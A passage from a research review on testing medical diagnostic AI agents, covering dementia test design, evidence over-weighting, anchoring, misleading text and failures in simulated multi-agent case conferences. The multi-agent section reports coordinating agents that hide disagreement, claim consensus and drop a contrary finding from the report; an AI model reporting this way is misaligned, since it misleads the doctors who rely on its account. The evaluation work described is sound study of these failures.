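Reporting the conflicting cases separately solves this only if there are enough of them. A test set of 1,000 patients would include 150, and the 95% margin of error on 55% would be

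1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 150) ≈ 0.08

or 8 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 63%. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients. AD-CARE's 10,303 cases would include about 1,500 conflicts at the same rate, which would bring the margin down to about 2.5 points, or somewhat more because some people appear several times.

Developers also need to define what counts as a conflict before looking at the agent's answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to count a case as conflicting because the agent got it wrong.

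### Pairs of similar patients

Another approach is to search existing records for cases in which the obvious answer is wrong. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with intensive care records and tested thirteen language models from 2025 or earlier. Each question gives the model 448 pieces of information about a patient, including measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care, and asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient has a particular disease.

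For each of 200 diseases, Yu and colleagues trained a statistical model to find the measurements that best separated patients with the disease from patients without it. They kept the top 20 and averaged the differences between two patients on these measurements to get a distance. Then they looked for two kinds of pair:

- In a divergence pair, one patient has the disease and the other doesn't, but they are closer together than three-quarters of the pairs in which both patients have it.
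- In a convergence pair, both patients have the disease, but they are further apart than three-quarters of such pairs.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it diagnoses both patients correctly. On the divergence pairs, GPT-4o diagnosed 68% of individual patients correctly but got credit for only 37% of pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the figures were 58% and 20%.

Much of that fall is expected, because getting both patients in a pair right is harder than getting one right. GPT-4o correctly identified about 50% of patients who had the disease and about 85% of those who didn't. If its two answers in each pair were unrelated, it would get 0.50 × 0.85, or about 43%, of pairs right. It got 37%, so it gave similar patients the same answer a little more often than it would have if its answers were unrelated. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama, and tossing a coin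 for each patient would give 25%. Llama got 20%, which suggests that it often missed the difference between the two patients that determined the diagnosis.

The pair score is useful because a model that always answers "no" gets half of the individual patients right but none of the pairs.

The models had a different weakness on the convergence pairs, where they answered no too often. GPT-4o identified the disease in 52% of these patients and in both members of 30% of pairs, and no model identified it in more than 53% of patients. Some of this is easy to correct. When Yu and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's confidence threshold for a yes so that its two error rates were equal, it identified about 65% of patients with the disease, up from 52%.

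Yu and colleagues also sorted 128,904 wrong answers into four types, using the explanations that the models had written:

| Failure | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial neglect | 34.0% | The model notices separate clues but misses what they mean together |
| Feature misweighting | 23.1% | The model gives a finding too much or too little weight |
| Comorbidity conflation | 22.7% | The model confuses the disease with the patient's other conditions |
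| Biomarker omission | 20.3% | The model mentions an important biomarker but leaves it out of the decision |

Combinatorial neglect caused nearly half of the errors in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, while weaker models more often left out a biomarker. Models with medical training omitted biomarkers least but had the most trouble combining findings. If the same holds for dementia agents, training the underlying model further on p-tau217 would not necessarily help it reconcile a positive blood test with a normal scan.

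The labels are diagnosis codes for the whole hospital stay, but the measurements cover only the first day, so they may miss a decisive finding that came later. Some of the diseases hardly show up in such data. One published example asks about degeneration of the neck vertebrae, but the model had no X-ray or doctor's notes. Three physicians agreed that the 448 items were enough for reliable diagnosis, but the paper gives no score for doctors on the same pairs, so it is hard to know how bad 0.37 is. The four failure types depend on the models' explanations, which may not describe what drove the answers.

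### Measuring what each finding does

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, hid some of the findings in a case, asked the model for the diagnosis again and measured how its preference changed. This method does not use explanations. They tested five small open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 900 general medical cases from three collections.

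The model chooses from a lettered list of diagnoses, and Liao and colleagues record the log probability it assigns to each letter. The margin for a diagnosis is its log probability minus that of the most probable alternative, so the margin is positive when the model ranks that diagnosis first. In the largest collection, they chose eight findings per case and tested all 256 combinations of showing and hiding them.

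This makes it possible to separate what two findings do together from what each does alone. For findings A and B,

interaction = margin(A and B) − margin(A) − margin(B) + margin(neither)

Suppose the margin for pneumonia is −1 with neither finding, 0 with fever alone, 0.5 with a cough alone and 3 with both. The interaction is 3 − 0 − 0.5 + (−1) = 1.5, so fever and a cough together raise the margin by 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The same method extends to three or more findings.

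Liao and colleagues warn against treating every large interaction as a mistake. Evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma, and two findings that carry the same information should together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. In all three collections, about half of the total strength of the interactions came from findings that supported competing diagnoses or cancelled each other out, and most of the rest was plausible support.

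Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions without knowing which model produced them. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions came from a group in which the absence of something raised support for a diagnosis. For example, "no recent travel" made some models more confident of asthma or of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. Liao and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious interactions in the sample, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often models make such errors.

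Even an invalid interaction may not change the diagnosis. Rash-related findings had an implausible effect on the margin for a groin hernia, but removing them increased that margin and left the hernia's rank unchanged. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, had a bigger effect. The margin for that disease fell by 9.5 in one model, where it still ranked first, and by 6.1 in another, where the diagnosis changed. Family history is relevant to this disease, but the models gave it too much weight.

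Accuracy didn't show how strongly the models relied on findings that actually supported the diagnosis, and ranking them by that reliance gave a different order than ranking them by accuracy.

The audit also shows why changing one result at a time isn't enough to find invalid interactions. Tests of single findings would have caught none of the 11 invalid interactions, and tests of pairs would have caught 4. Tests of groups of three caught all 11, but that was guaranteed because Liao and colleagues drew the sample from an analysis of groups of up to three.

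### A test for a dementia agent

A developer could apply the same idea to a dementia agent by taking one patient, such as the 72-year-old, and varying four of her results while keeping the rest of her record the same. Each result would have two possible values, both well away from any cut-off (sweeps across the cut-offs are a separate test). Combining the values in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, versions of the patient.

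The test is meant to cover combinations such as a high p-tau217 with a poor MoCA score and a normal hippocampus. Changing one result at a time from an all-normal record would require only five versions, but none would contain such a combination.

The developer should change the numbers at the point where the aggregator reads them. If someone typed in a new hippocampal volume but left the old MRI in place, AD-CARE's own tool would measure the scan and contradict the change. The agent should also report the probability of amyloid and the clinical stage separately each time. These are the directions to expect:

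| Change | Probability of amyloid | Clinical stage |
|---|---|---|
| p-tau217 from clearly low to clearly high | Large rise | No change |
| Hippocampus from normal to shrunken | Small rise | No change |
| APOE ε4 from no copies to one | Small rise | No change |
| MoCA from 28 to 18 | Small rise at most | More impaired |

An agent that moves the stage when only the gene changes has failed, even if its final label happens to be right.

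Published error rates give a rough idea of how much an agent's estimate should change when one test result changes. The 72-year-old's positive blood test had a likelihood ratio of 9, and a negative result would have one of 1/9 on the same error rates. Changing the result from negative to positive should therefore multiply the odds of amyloid by 81. On the illustrative figures used for the 72-year-old's scan, changing the hippocampus from normal to shrunken should multiply the odds by 4.5. The gene should have a slightly smaller effect than the hippocampus. An agent need not match these figures exactly, but one that responds more to the hippocampus than to the blood test is wrongly giving the weaker evidence more weight.

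It is best to compare odds, because percentages can create interactions that aren't there. With a 40% prior and tests that err independently, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities of amyloid:

| | Normal hippocampus | Shrunken hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Low p-tau217 | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| High p-tau217 | 76.2% | 93.5% |

The shrunken hippocampus raises the odds by the same factor of 4.5 in both rows. This adds 11.3 points to the probability in the first row and 17.3 in the second, where the blood test is positive, so an agent that always added 11 points would be making a mistake.

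The test should include a result whose weight ought to depend on another finding. For example, a high p-tau217 reading should count for less when the record mentions kidney disease. Adding kidney disease as a fifth item doubles the number of versions to 32. A sixth item that should make no difference, such as the day of the week the patient saw the doctor, would show how much irrelevant details change the answers.

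To measure consistency, the developer should run every version several times, varying the order of the results and the wording of the request, and count an effect only if it is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Liao and colleagues applied this kind of filter to 300 suspicious interactions, keeping those that persisted when they changed the wording, the order of the diagnoses and the way of hiding a finding. That left 120, and the share that reviewers confirmed as real problems rose from 55% to 80%.

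Evaluators should separately check whether an agent treats a missing test result as a normal one, by hiding the result. If the record contains no p-tau217 result, the agent's probability of amyloid should fall between the probabilities it gives for a low and a high reading, rather than match the one for a low reading.

A doctor should review the versions before they are run, since some combinations will be rare or odd. Flagging a result as implausible and requesting a repeat may be the right response from the agent. Evaluators should then repeat the whole set with perhaps 20 or 30 starting patients of different ages and levels of education, because an agent that diagnoses the 72-year-old correctly could still misdiagnose an 88-year-old.

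This test needs no recorded diagnosis, so circular labels can't distort it. It depends on accurate estimates of each diagnostic test's error rates, and it can't show how often the agent is right about real patients, which requires real conflicting cases and an independent reference. But it can distinguish between agents with similar accuracy. AD-CARE's eight backbone models would be a good place to start, because their accuracy within the agent differed by less than two points.

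## Do agents give one source too much weight?

An agent that raises the 72-year-old's chance of amyloid from 40% to 86% after one positive blood test is relying on that test heavily. It is right to do so, because the test has a likelihood ratio of 9. Over-weighting means changing the diagnosis by more than a result's likelihood ratio warrants. In log odds, the weight that an agent gives a result is

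weight = (log odds after the result − log odds before it) / log(likelihood ratio)

A weight of 1 is correct, a higher weight is over-weighting, and a weight between 0 and 1 is under-weighting. If the agent then read the normal hippocampal volume and lowered its estimate from 86% to 50%, it would have given the scan nearly three times the correct weight. Details that carry no information, such as the order of the results, have a likelihood ratio of 1, so any change they cause in the estimate is over-weighting.

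*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives two marks out of five to a model that substantially overreacts to new evidence or underweights it. The size of the error can be calculated from estimates made before and after a test. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* reports such estimates of the chance of pneumonia from a 2023 language model and 553 clinicians. The ratios below are approximate because they come from the median answers and the midpoints of the reference ranges.

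| | Reference | Language model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 34% | 72% | 80% |
| After a positive result | 56% | 95% | 95% |
| Implied likelihood ratio, positive | 2.5 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| After a negative result | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Implied likelihood ratio, negative | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The model gave both results about twice their proper weight. The clinicians gave the positive result 1.7 times its proper weight and the negative result 1.3 times. The model and the clinicians also started with prior probabilities that were far too high, which correcting the weights would not fix.

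### Stronger evidence or too much weight?

In most experiments on over-weighting, researchers give a model text and an image that disagree, then count how often its answer agrees with the text. A high count doesn't by itself show that the model over-weights text, because the text may be the better evidence.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the two in four small open-weight models, using documents and everyday photographs. They measured how strongly each model favoured an answer with only the text, with only the image and with neither. Then they showed it both and fitted this rule:

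log odds with both = prior + β₁ × text evidence + β₂ × image evidence

The rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences. It predicted them much better than a rule in which the model follows whichever source it is more confident about. With clear images and intact text, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, largely because the text stated the answer outright. On one set of photographs, the model Qwen3.5-4B gave the text two-thirds of the weight it gave the image but still leaned towards the text, because the text evidence was nearly three times as strong.

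These weights compare how a model interprets a result alongside other results with how it interprets the same result alone. If an aggregator overestimates the reliability of a blood test by the same amount whether it reads the test alone or beside a scan, β will be 1 despite the error. A developer needs the test's actual error rates to detect this.

The same problem affects a chest X-ray result in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026). Models classified 1,000 cases as normal or abnormal from an X-ray and the accompanying clinical text. GPT-5 was right in 83% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but was 82% when they swapped the image instead. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost identical.

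But GPT-5 was also right in 83% of cases from the text alone, compared with 67% from the image alone. If its errors were equally common in both directions, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 4.9 for the text and 2.0 for the image, so following the text was the better choice whenever the two conflicted. A model that always followed the text would score 17% after the text swap. GPT-5 scored 18%, which is consistent with correct weighting. It may still have underused the image, since a clear X-ray should sometimes outweigh a vague note, and adding the image to the text did not improve its accuracy. Measuring how much it underused the image would require its probabilities for each case.

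### Listing the right diagnosis and choosing it

In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on harder cases with more kinds of evidence. They collected 452 complex published cases, 398 in English and 54 in Chinese, with an average of eight images each. The evidence included medical histories, laboratory results, CT and MRI scans, and microscope images of tissue. Eighteen models first listed possible diagnoses, then chose the final diagnosis from four options. Two physicians with 35 and 41 years of experience did the English cases together and agreed on each answer.

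These are some of the results for the English cases. In the last column, the models read experts' written findings instead of the images.

| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct choice from images | Correct choice from experts' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 77.1% | 72.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6% | 60.5% | 75.1% |
| o3 | 86.2% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 73.6% | 49.9% | 65.6% |
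| HuatuoGPT-Vision (7B) | 60.7% | 38.7% | 52.3% |

GPT-5.2 listed the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians but chose it much less often. The gap between listing and choosing averaged about 20 points across the models, compared with 5 for the physicians. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct diagnosis most often, at 64.6%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Chen and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to combine different kinds of evidence. Some of the gap may come from the test's design. GPT-5 drew the three wrong options from its own list of plausible diagnoses, so they were probably more tempting to language models than to doctors. GPT-5 also judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis. A separate test avoided the first problem by asking models for a final diagnosis without giving them options. The leading models' final answers still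 scored about one point out of five lower on average than their lists, although naming one diagnosis is harder for anyone than naming several.

The last column shows that poor image reading caused many of the errors. Replacing the images with experts' findings raised accuracy by 11 to 19 points in all nine models tested. GPT-5.2 and o3 then did slightly better than the physicians, who had read the images themselves. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the experts' findings could include some interpretation. But GPT-5.2 still chose wrongly in a quarter of cases, and those errors can't have come from misreading images, because it wasn't shown any.

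The clearest sign of over-weighting came from removing the written history and examination findings. Chen and colleagues did this with three models of about 7 billion parameters:

| | All evidence | Written history removed | Replaced with random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 36.9% | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 38.7% | 42.2% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.9% | 34.4% | 34.7% |

A model that weighed every finding properly would not do better, on average, with less information. Lingshu got 28 more cases right without the patient's history. It kept 19 of those when random text of the same length replaced the history, so the history's content did more harm than its length. The other two models gained 14 cases and 2 cases without the history, which could be chance. The wrong options also had to be plausible given the history, which made it less useful for choosing between the options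 than it would be in a clinic. These were weak models, given that guessing would score 25%, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

### Evidence Sensitivity

To find out which evidence the models were using, Chen and colleagues removed one kind at a time and measured how far the probabilities of the four options moved. They call this Evidence Sensitivity:

S = JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

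P is the set of probabilities with all the evidence, Q is the set without the item, and M is the average of the two. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. S is 0 if removing the item changes nothing, and with logarithms to base 2 it can't exceed 1. Suppose a model gives one diagnosis 70% and the other three 10% each, and removing the CT scan changes all four to 25%. The sensitivity to the CT scan, S, is then 0.15.

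S was calculated twice for each item, once with the model given the image and once with it given the expert's description of the image. The two values should be similar, but in most cases one was high and the other low. For microscope images, the description influenced the model more than the image did in over 70% of cases.

The mismatch score is the sum of the squared differences between the text and image values, divided by the sum of the squared text values. It would be 0 if the two values always matched and 1 if the model ignored images. The three small models scored 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98. The model with the lowest score was also the most accurate, but three models with such similar scores are little evidence of a general link between mismatch and accuracy.

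Chen and colleagues then tried to correct the neglect of microscope images by adding an instruction to give them primary weight. This slightly reduced the mismatch and gained one, three and six correct answers out of 398. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL further on images, half of them microscopy. It gained six correct answers, compared with three after ordinary medical training. These gains are too small to show that either method works. The instruction could also do harm, because a tissue sample from the wrong place should not outweigh a good scan.

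Evidence Sensitivity measures how far a result moves an answer, but not how far it should move it. A biopsy that settles the diagnosis, for example, should score high. The measure also ignores direction, so a result that wrongly lowers the probability of a disease can score the same as one that rightly raises it.

### Misleading text beside an eye scan

Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, tested whether a false statement could override a visible finding. They showed FundusExpert-1B, an eye-disease model with 1 billion parameters, 100 photographs of the retina and asked whether each showed bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits. Half showed bleeding and half showed drusen. In four of the five conditions, they also used a commercial detection program to outline the real finding.

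| What the model received | Bleeding identified | Drusen identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| Outline added | 56% | 94% | 75% |
| Outline and a correct statement | 72% | 98% | 85% |
| Outline and a false statement | 26% | 66% | 46% |
| Outline, false statement and step-by-step reasoning | 8% | 64% | 36% |

The statement described the findings only as "suggestive of" one condition or the other. When the statement was false, the model gave the false answer for 54 photographs, up from 25 with the outline alone. Asking the model to first describe the lesions step by step made the results worse.

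It is hard to say how much of this was over-weighting, since the model had no information about how reliable the statement was. If such statements were usually right, following one over an image that the model read with 75% accuracy would be reasonable. In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, Park and Park added a general description of what bleeding looks like. The description contained no information about the patient, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have affected the diagnosis. However, the share of drusen cases that the model identified fell from 82% to 72%.

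The study covers one very small model, two findings and one set of photographs. Nobody checked the outlines against an expert's, and the model performed close to chance without help.

### When every result arrives as text

AD-CARE's aggregator doesn't analyze the MRI itself, because a separate program measures the hippocampus and passes on a number. If that program is accurate, this removes the bottleneck that Chen and colleagues found. It also removes most of the competition between text and images, since blood results, brain volumes and genetic-risk scores all reach the aggregator as words and numbers. But one result may arrive as a bare figure and another as a confident paragraph, and the aggregator could weigh them differently for that reason alone.

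The wording of a patient's account affects how accurately small models answer. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money worries and the other by family and tradition. Twelve open models with at most 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinician's voice and about 54% in the patients' voices.

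One case involved a patient with frontotemporal dementia. The clinician's version included "no hallucinations", and eight of eleven models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of that dementia. In the patient's version, the same fact was worded as "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations.

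The patients' retellings were more than twice as long as the clinician's account, but length doesn't seem to explain the drop, which was similar for shorter retellings (9.4 points) and longer ones (9.8 points). The retellings also contained extra details, so wording may not be the only cause.

Irrelevant material can also make weaker models less accurate. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five unrelated reports, such as a knee X-ray, to each chest X-ray case. Accuracy fell from 79% to 66% in LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, but only from 86% to 84% in GPT-5. For a current aggregator, a long record full of old reports is probably less of a danger than one relevant result described at greater length than the others. A chest X-ray agent has favoured the tool with the more detailed output, but no dementia experiment has varied the length or detail of a tool's output while keeping its result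 the same.

Confident wording is a danger partly because language models add it themselves. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models rewriting clinical text tended to turn uncertain findings into certain ones, and that telling them to preserve the uncertainty didn't fully prevent this. An agent that summarises its tools' outputs before combining them could turn an intermediate p-tau217 result into a positive one. It would then give the blood test too much weight, even if it weighted positive results correctly. The same risk applies to a remedy that Singh and colleagues tested, in which the model first rewrites the patient's account as a clinical summary. Rewriting halved the loss of accuracy, but the models sometimes invented plausible details.

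In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a single sentence that doubted a patient's symptoms or blamed the patient skewed treatment decisions for conditions such as fibromyalgia. A note that the 72-year-old "claims" her memory is getting worse might have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this in dementia.

### The first result and the previous estimate

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to early information. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Google's open model Gemma 4 consistently favoured earlier items, but that the effect was about five times as large in some conditions as in others. A correction for this bias that is measured with one prompt might therefore be wrong for another.

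*CLIMB* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on patients who had two diseases of equal severity. The model found the disease whose findings were presented first in the consultation about twice as often as the other, even though it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. If the same thing happened with an older patient who had both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease, presenting the amyloid result first might lead the agent to miss the Lewy body disease.

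An early test result can also lead a model to settle on a diagnosis too soon. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), revealing the key laboratory result early could prompt a model to answer at once. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* that reordering the same findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

When agents seem to anchor on the first item, they may be giving too much weight to its content rather than its position. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, growing portions of conversations between emergency nurses and patients and asked them to judge how urgent each case was. The models' agreement with the correct urgency level barely improved after the first four turns, in which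 the patient gave the main complaint. Deleting later turns made almost no difference.

When the researchers moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the models' final agreement returned to its usual level, so the models gave the complaint weight even when it came last. The probability that the four open models assigned to the correct urgency level typically fell by a factor of two to six as they read the rest of the conversation. Three clinicians who read 50 of the conversations scored about 0.9 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, while the best model scored 0.295. A language model had written those conversations from hospital records, but the models showed the same pattern on 50 that clinicians wrote.

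An agent can also anchor on its own earlier estimate. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate the risk that intensive care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the current measurements unchanged, raising the previous estimate they supplied from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points.

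The 10% and 90% figures were arbitrary, so they should have had no effect. If they had summarised independent evidence about the patient, the odds should have differed by a factor of 81. The model had no way to distinguish these cases, which is a reason to give an aggregator the evidence behind an earlier estimate along with the number. When Zeng and Zhang showed eight models their own real earlier estimates, the average error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The main model was barely better than chance at this task to begin with, so a more capable one might be less affected. AD-CARE's aggregator reads the chat history, which could expose it to the same problem when a doctor adds a new result to an old case.

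Zeng and Zhang also found that the model reacted more to worsening results than to improving ones. Strongly worsening breathing measurements raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while matching improvements lowered it by 26. Part of the difference remained after they adjusted for how far each estimate could rise or fall. Changes of equal size don't necessarily have equal likelihood ratios, so some of the imbalance may be justified. A dementia agent with the same tendency would respond more to a positive p-tau217 result than to an equally informative negative one.

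### Genetic risk

An agent could easily give genetic risk too much weight, because a risk calculator's output looks like a ready-made estimate for the patient. No published experiment appears to have changed only APOE status or a polygenic score in a dementia record and measured the effect on a language model's diagnosis. *DiagnoLLM* (2025) describes an Alzheimer's system that reads APOE status, but a separate neural network makes the diagnosis and the language model only explains it. Its example of a carrier with an 83% probability of the disease therefore can't show how a language model would weigh the gene.

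The closest evidence is about family history. In the audit by Liao and colleagues, small models gave too much weight to a family history of myasthenia gravis. Across their largest set of cases, interactions involving background and history were uncommon, but they were almost twice as strong on average as those between findings that supported the diagnosis. Medical reviewers accepted 18 of the 20 they checked, so a strong effect was usually reasonable. The myasthenia case may be different because the family history included the name of the disease, and a line such as "Alzheimer's polygenic risk: 95th percentile" also includes the name of a disease.

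The 16-version test described earlier would measure the gene's effect on an agent's estimate, because one of its changes gives the 72-year-old a copy of APOE ε4. Based on the carrier rates used to set her prior, that change should multiply her odds of amyloid by a little over three. An agent that gave her a 50% chance as a non-carrier should give her about 77% as a carrier, whether the gene comes first or last in the record.

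## Do agents ignore contradictory findings?

An agent ignores a result when it gives that result a weight of zero. The 72-year-old's normal hippocampus should lower her probability of amyloid from 86% to 76%, so an agent that reads the scan and stays at 86% has ignored it. Its report could do this in three ways:

- Omission: the report cites the positive blood test and the APOE ε4 variant but never mentions the hippocampus.
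- Non-use: the report lists "normal hippocampal volume" among the findings, but the probability stays at 86%.
- Explaining away: the report blames the normal volume on movement during the scan, although nothing in her record suggests that she moved.

An agent can correctly explain a contradictory finding and still be wrong to give it zero weight. For example, it could fairly write that a patient's hippocampus is normal because it is too early for shrinkage, since amyloid usually appears years before the hippocampus shrinks. But the scan's likelihood ratio of 0.53 already accounts for this, because its calculation includes the 40% of patients with amyloid who have a normal hippocampus.

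A doctor can spot an omitted result by comparing the report with the list of results, and can check an explanation against the record. It is harder to tell when an agent mentions a result but doesn't use it, because the report looks complete. This failure accounted for a fifth of the wrong answers in SUP-MIMIC. The best check is to hide the result, ask again, and see whether the diagnosis changes, as Liao and colleagues did. This can also show that an agent used a result it didn't mention.

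### Ten failures in simulated medical teams

The most detailed medical evidence comes from studying teams of language models rather than single aggregators. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems that imitate a hospital case conference. Several copies of one language model answer a multiple-choice question, often under job titles such as radiologist or surgeon, then review each other's answers. In most systems, a coordinating agent also writes up their views or decides the final answer. The questions came from medical exams, research abstracts and collections of medical images.

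The researchers collected 3,600 logs of these discussions. GPT-5.2 read 720 of them alongside the correct answers and described what had gone wrong, and two clinical experts sorted the descriptions into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently annotated another 360 logs using this list and reported no failure outside it, though working from a list makes new types easier to miss. Their agreement on the existing types was good, at 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

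Zhu and colleagues counted the failures with MedAgentAudit, an automated auditor that runs on Gemini 3 Flash. It read the discussions at fixed points, without interfering, and flagged any of the ten failures. The audit covered 14,400 cases. In each of the six systems, four models each answered 100 questions from each of six collections.

Clinical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgements without seeing its answers. For each type of failure, they reviewed 20 steps that it had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three experts judged each step by majority vote. They rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures that the auditor had missed.

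| Failure | Share of cases flagged | Flags that experts rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views | 98.42% | 3 |
| An agent shows no specialist knowledge | 42.73% | 8 |
| Authority bias: a claim wins because of who made it | 28.76% | 7 |
| The team lacks the right specialist | 22.71% | 1 |
| The answer changes between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 4 |
| An agent misreads or invents a finding | 16.63% | 7 |
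| Unresolved conflict: incompatible claims stay in the discussion | 9.33% | 6 |
| Contradiction neglect: the decision rests on incompatible reasons | 5.48% | 3 |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 6 |
| An agent doesn't use the image or text it was given | 4.59% | 3 |

The shares count only cases that included the relevant step. Removing the flags that the experts rejected would lower authority bias to about 19% of cases and unresolved conflicts to 6.5%. This correction is rough because the experts judged single steps, while the shares count whole cases.

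If the auditor missed failures, the true rates are higher than reported. The experts checked 20 unflagged steps for neglected contradictions and found one. The auditor flagged fewer than 5% of all the steps it checked for this failure, so if it missed a failure in one in 20 of the rest, the true rate would be nearly double. One case is too few to establish how often it missed them. The experts also agreed with each other only moderately on neglected contradictions (0.41), authority bias (0.48) and overridden minorities (0.50), and in a quarter of cases the auditor was judging the work of the model it was built on.

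*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) puts the figure for overridden minorities at 24–38% of cases, much higher than the current 5.11%, apparently because it used an earlier version of the same study. The 5.11% is a share of all discussions, including many in which the agents agreed from the start and there was no minority to override. The share of correct minorities that were overridden must therefore be higher than 5.11%.

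### A correct reading outvoted

In one published case, three copies of the model GLM-4.6V looked at the same scan to judge whether a patient's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, were enlarged. The copy playing a radiologist answered that they were, possibly because a mass was pressing on the brain. The copies playing a cardiologist and an internal medicine doctor answered that the ventricles were normal.

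The coordinating agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant. It then chose "normal" because two of the three agents supported that answer, and the team's final answer was wrong. This is non-use because the agent recorded the contrary finding but gave it no weight against the vote.

All three agents were the same model looking at the same image, so the radiologist's job title did not guarantee a better reading and was not enough reason for the coordinating agent to trust it. In another case, two specialists kept their answer about a pelvic CT scan, but the coordinating agent sided with the agent labelled "Radiology", which Zhu and colleagues classify as authority bias. In both cases, the coordinating agent needed to look at the image again.

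Authority bias became more common in later rounds of discussion. The auditor flagged it in 35.30% of the coordinating agents' summaries in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75in the third. The number of summaries fell from 4,802 to 310 and then to 96, because teams usually stopped once they agreed. The later rounds therefore contain the cases that teams found hardest to settle, which may explain some or all of the rise. The mix of text and image questions doesn't explain it, because about half of the summaries in every round concerned images and the rate rose for both types, from 12% to 46% for text and from 59% to 92% for images. Comparing the same cases across rounds would show whether discussion itself makes the bias worse.

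The choice of model also made a large difference. On text questions, the auditor flagged authority bias in 3% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 34% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On images, the rates were 23% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for a Qwen3 model of similar size. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so current rates could be lower.

### How a team agrees without checking

In nearly every case, at least one agent repeated an earlier view without adding anything or checking it against the evidence. One question was whether ultrasound helps doctors insert a tube into a neck vein. In the study the agents had to read, ultrasound made no difference for 188 patients and helped the other 52. All three agents answered "yes" based on those 52. A reviewing agent then repeated the same point, and the team unanimously answered "yes" when the correct answer was "maybe".

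An agent that only repeats another adds no evidence, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of a second program that recalculates the same hippocampal volume. Consistent with this, a single model answered 73.7% of all the questions correctly, while five of the six team systems scored between 73.3% and 74.3% and the sixth scored 70.2%.

The coordinating agent's summary can also hide disagreement. Three agents chose the same wrong answer to a question about which lymph nodes count as distant in oesophageal cancer, but they used staging rules that contradicted each other. The coordinating agent reported that they agreed and attributed the differences to terminology. Researchers who study automatic opinion summaries call this opinion smoothing, and *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes it as a particular problem when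 a minority holds strong views.

The loss grows if the next agent works from the summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested how well six models passed on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the original record. The tasks weren't medical, but a clinical agent that updates its last report instead of rereading the test results works the same way.

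A team of agents assessing the 72-year-old could reach a false consensus like this. The imaging agent reports a normal hippocampus, but the coordinating agent writes that the findings are "broadly consistent with early Alzheimer's disease". The next agent reads only that sentence and agrees, and her doctor receives a report that the specialists were unanimous. The diagnosis may be right, but the doctor would think several opinions supported it, when no agent had rechecked the evidence and the report had left out the one contrary result.

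### From simulated doctors to instruments

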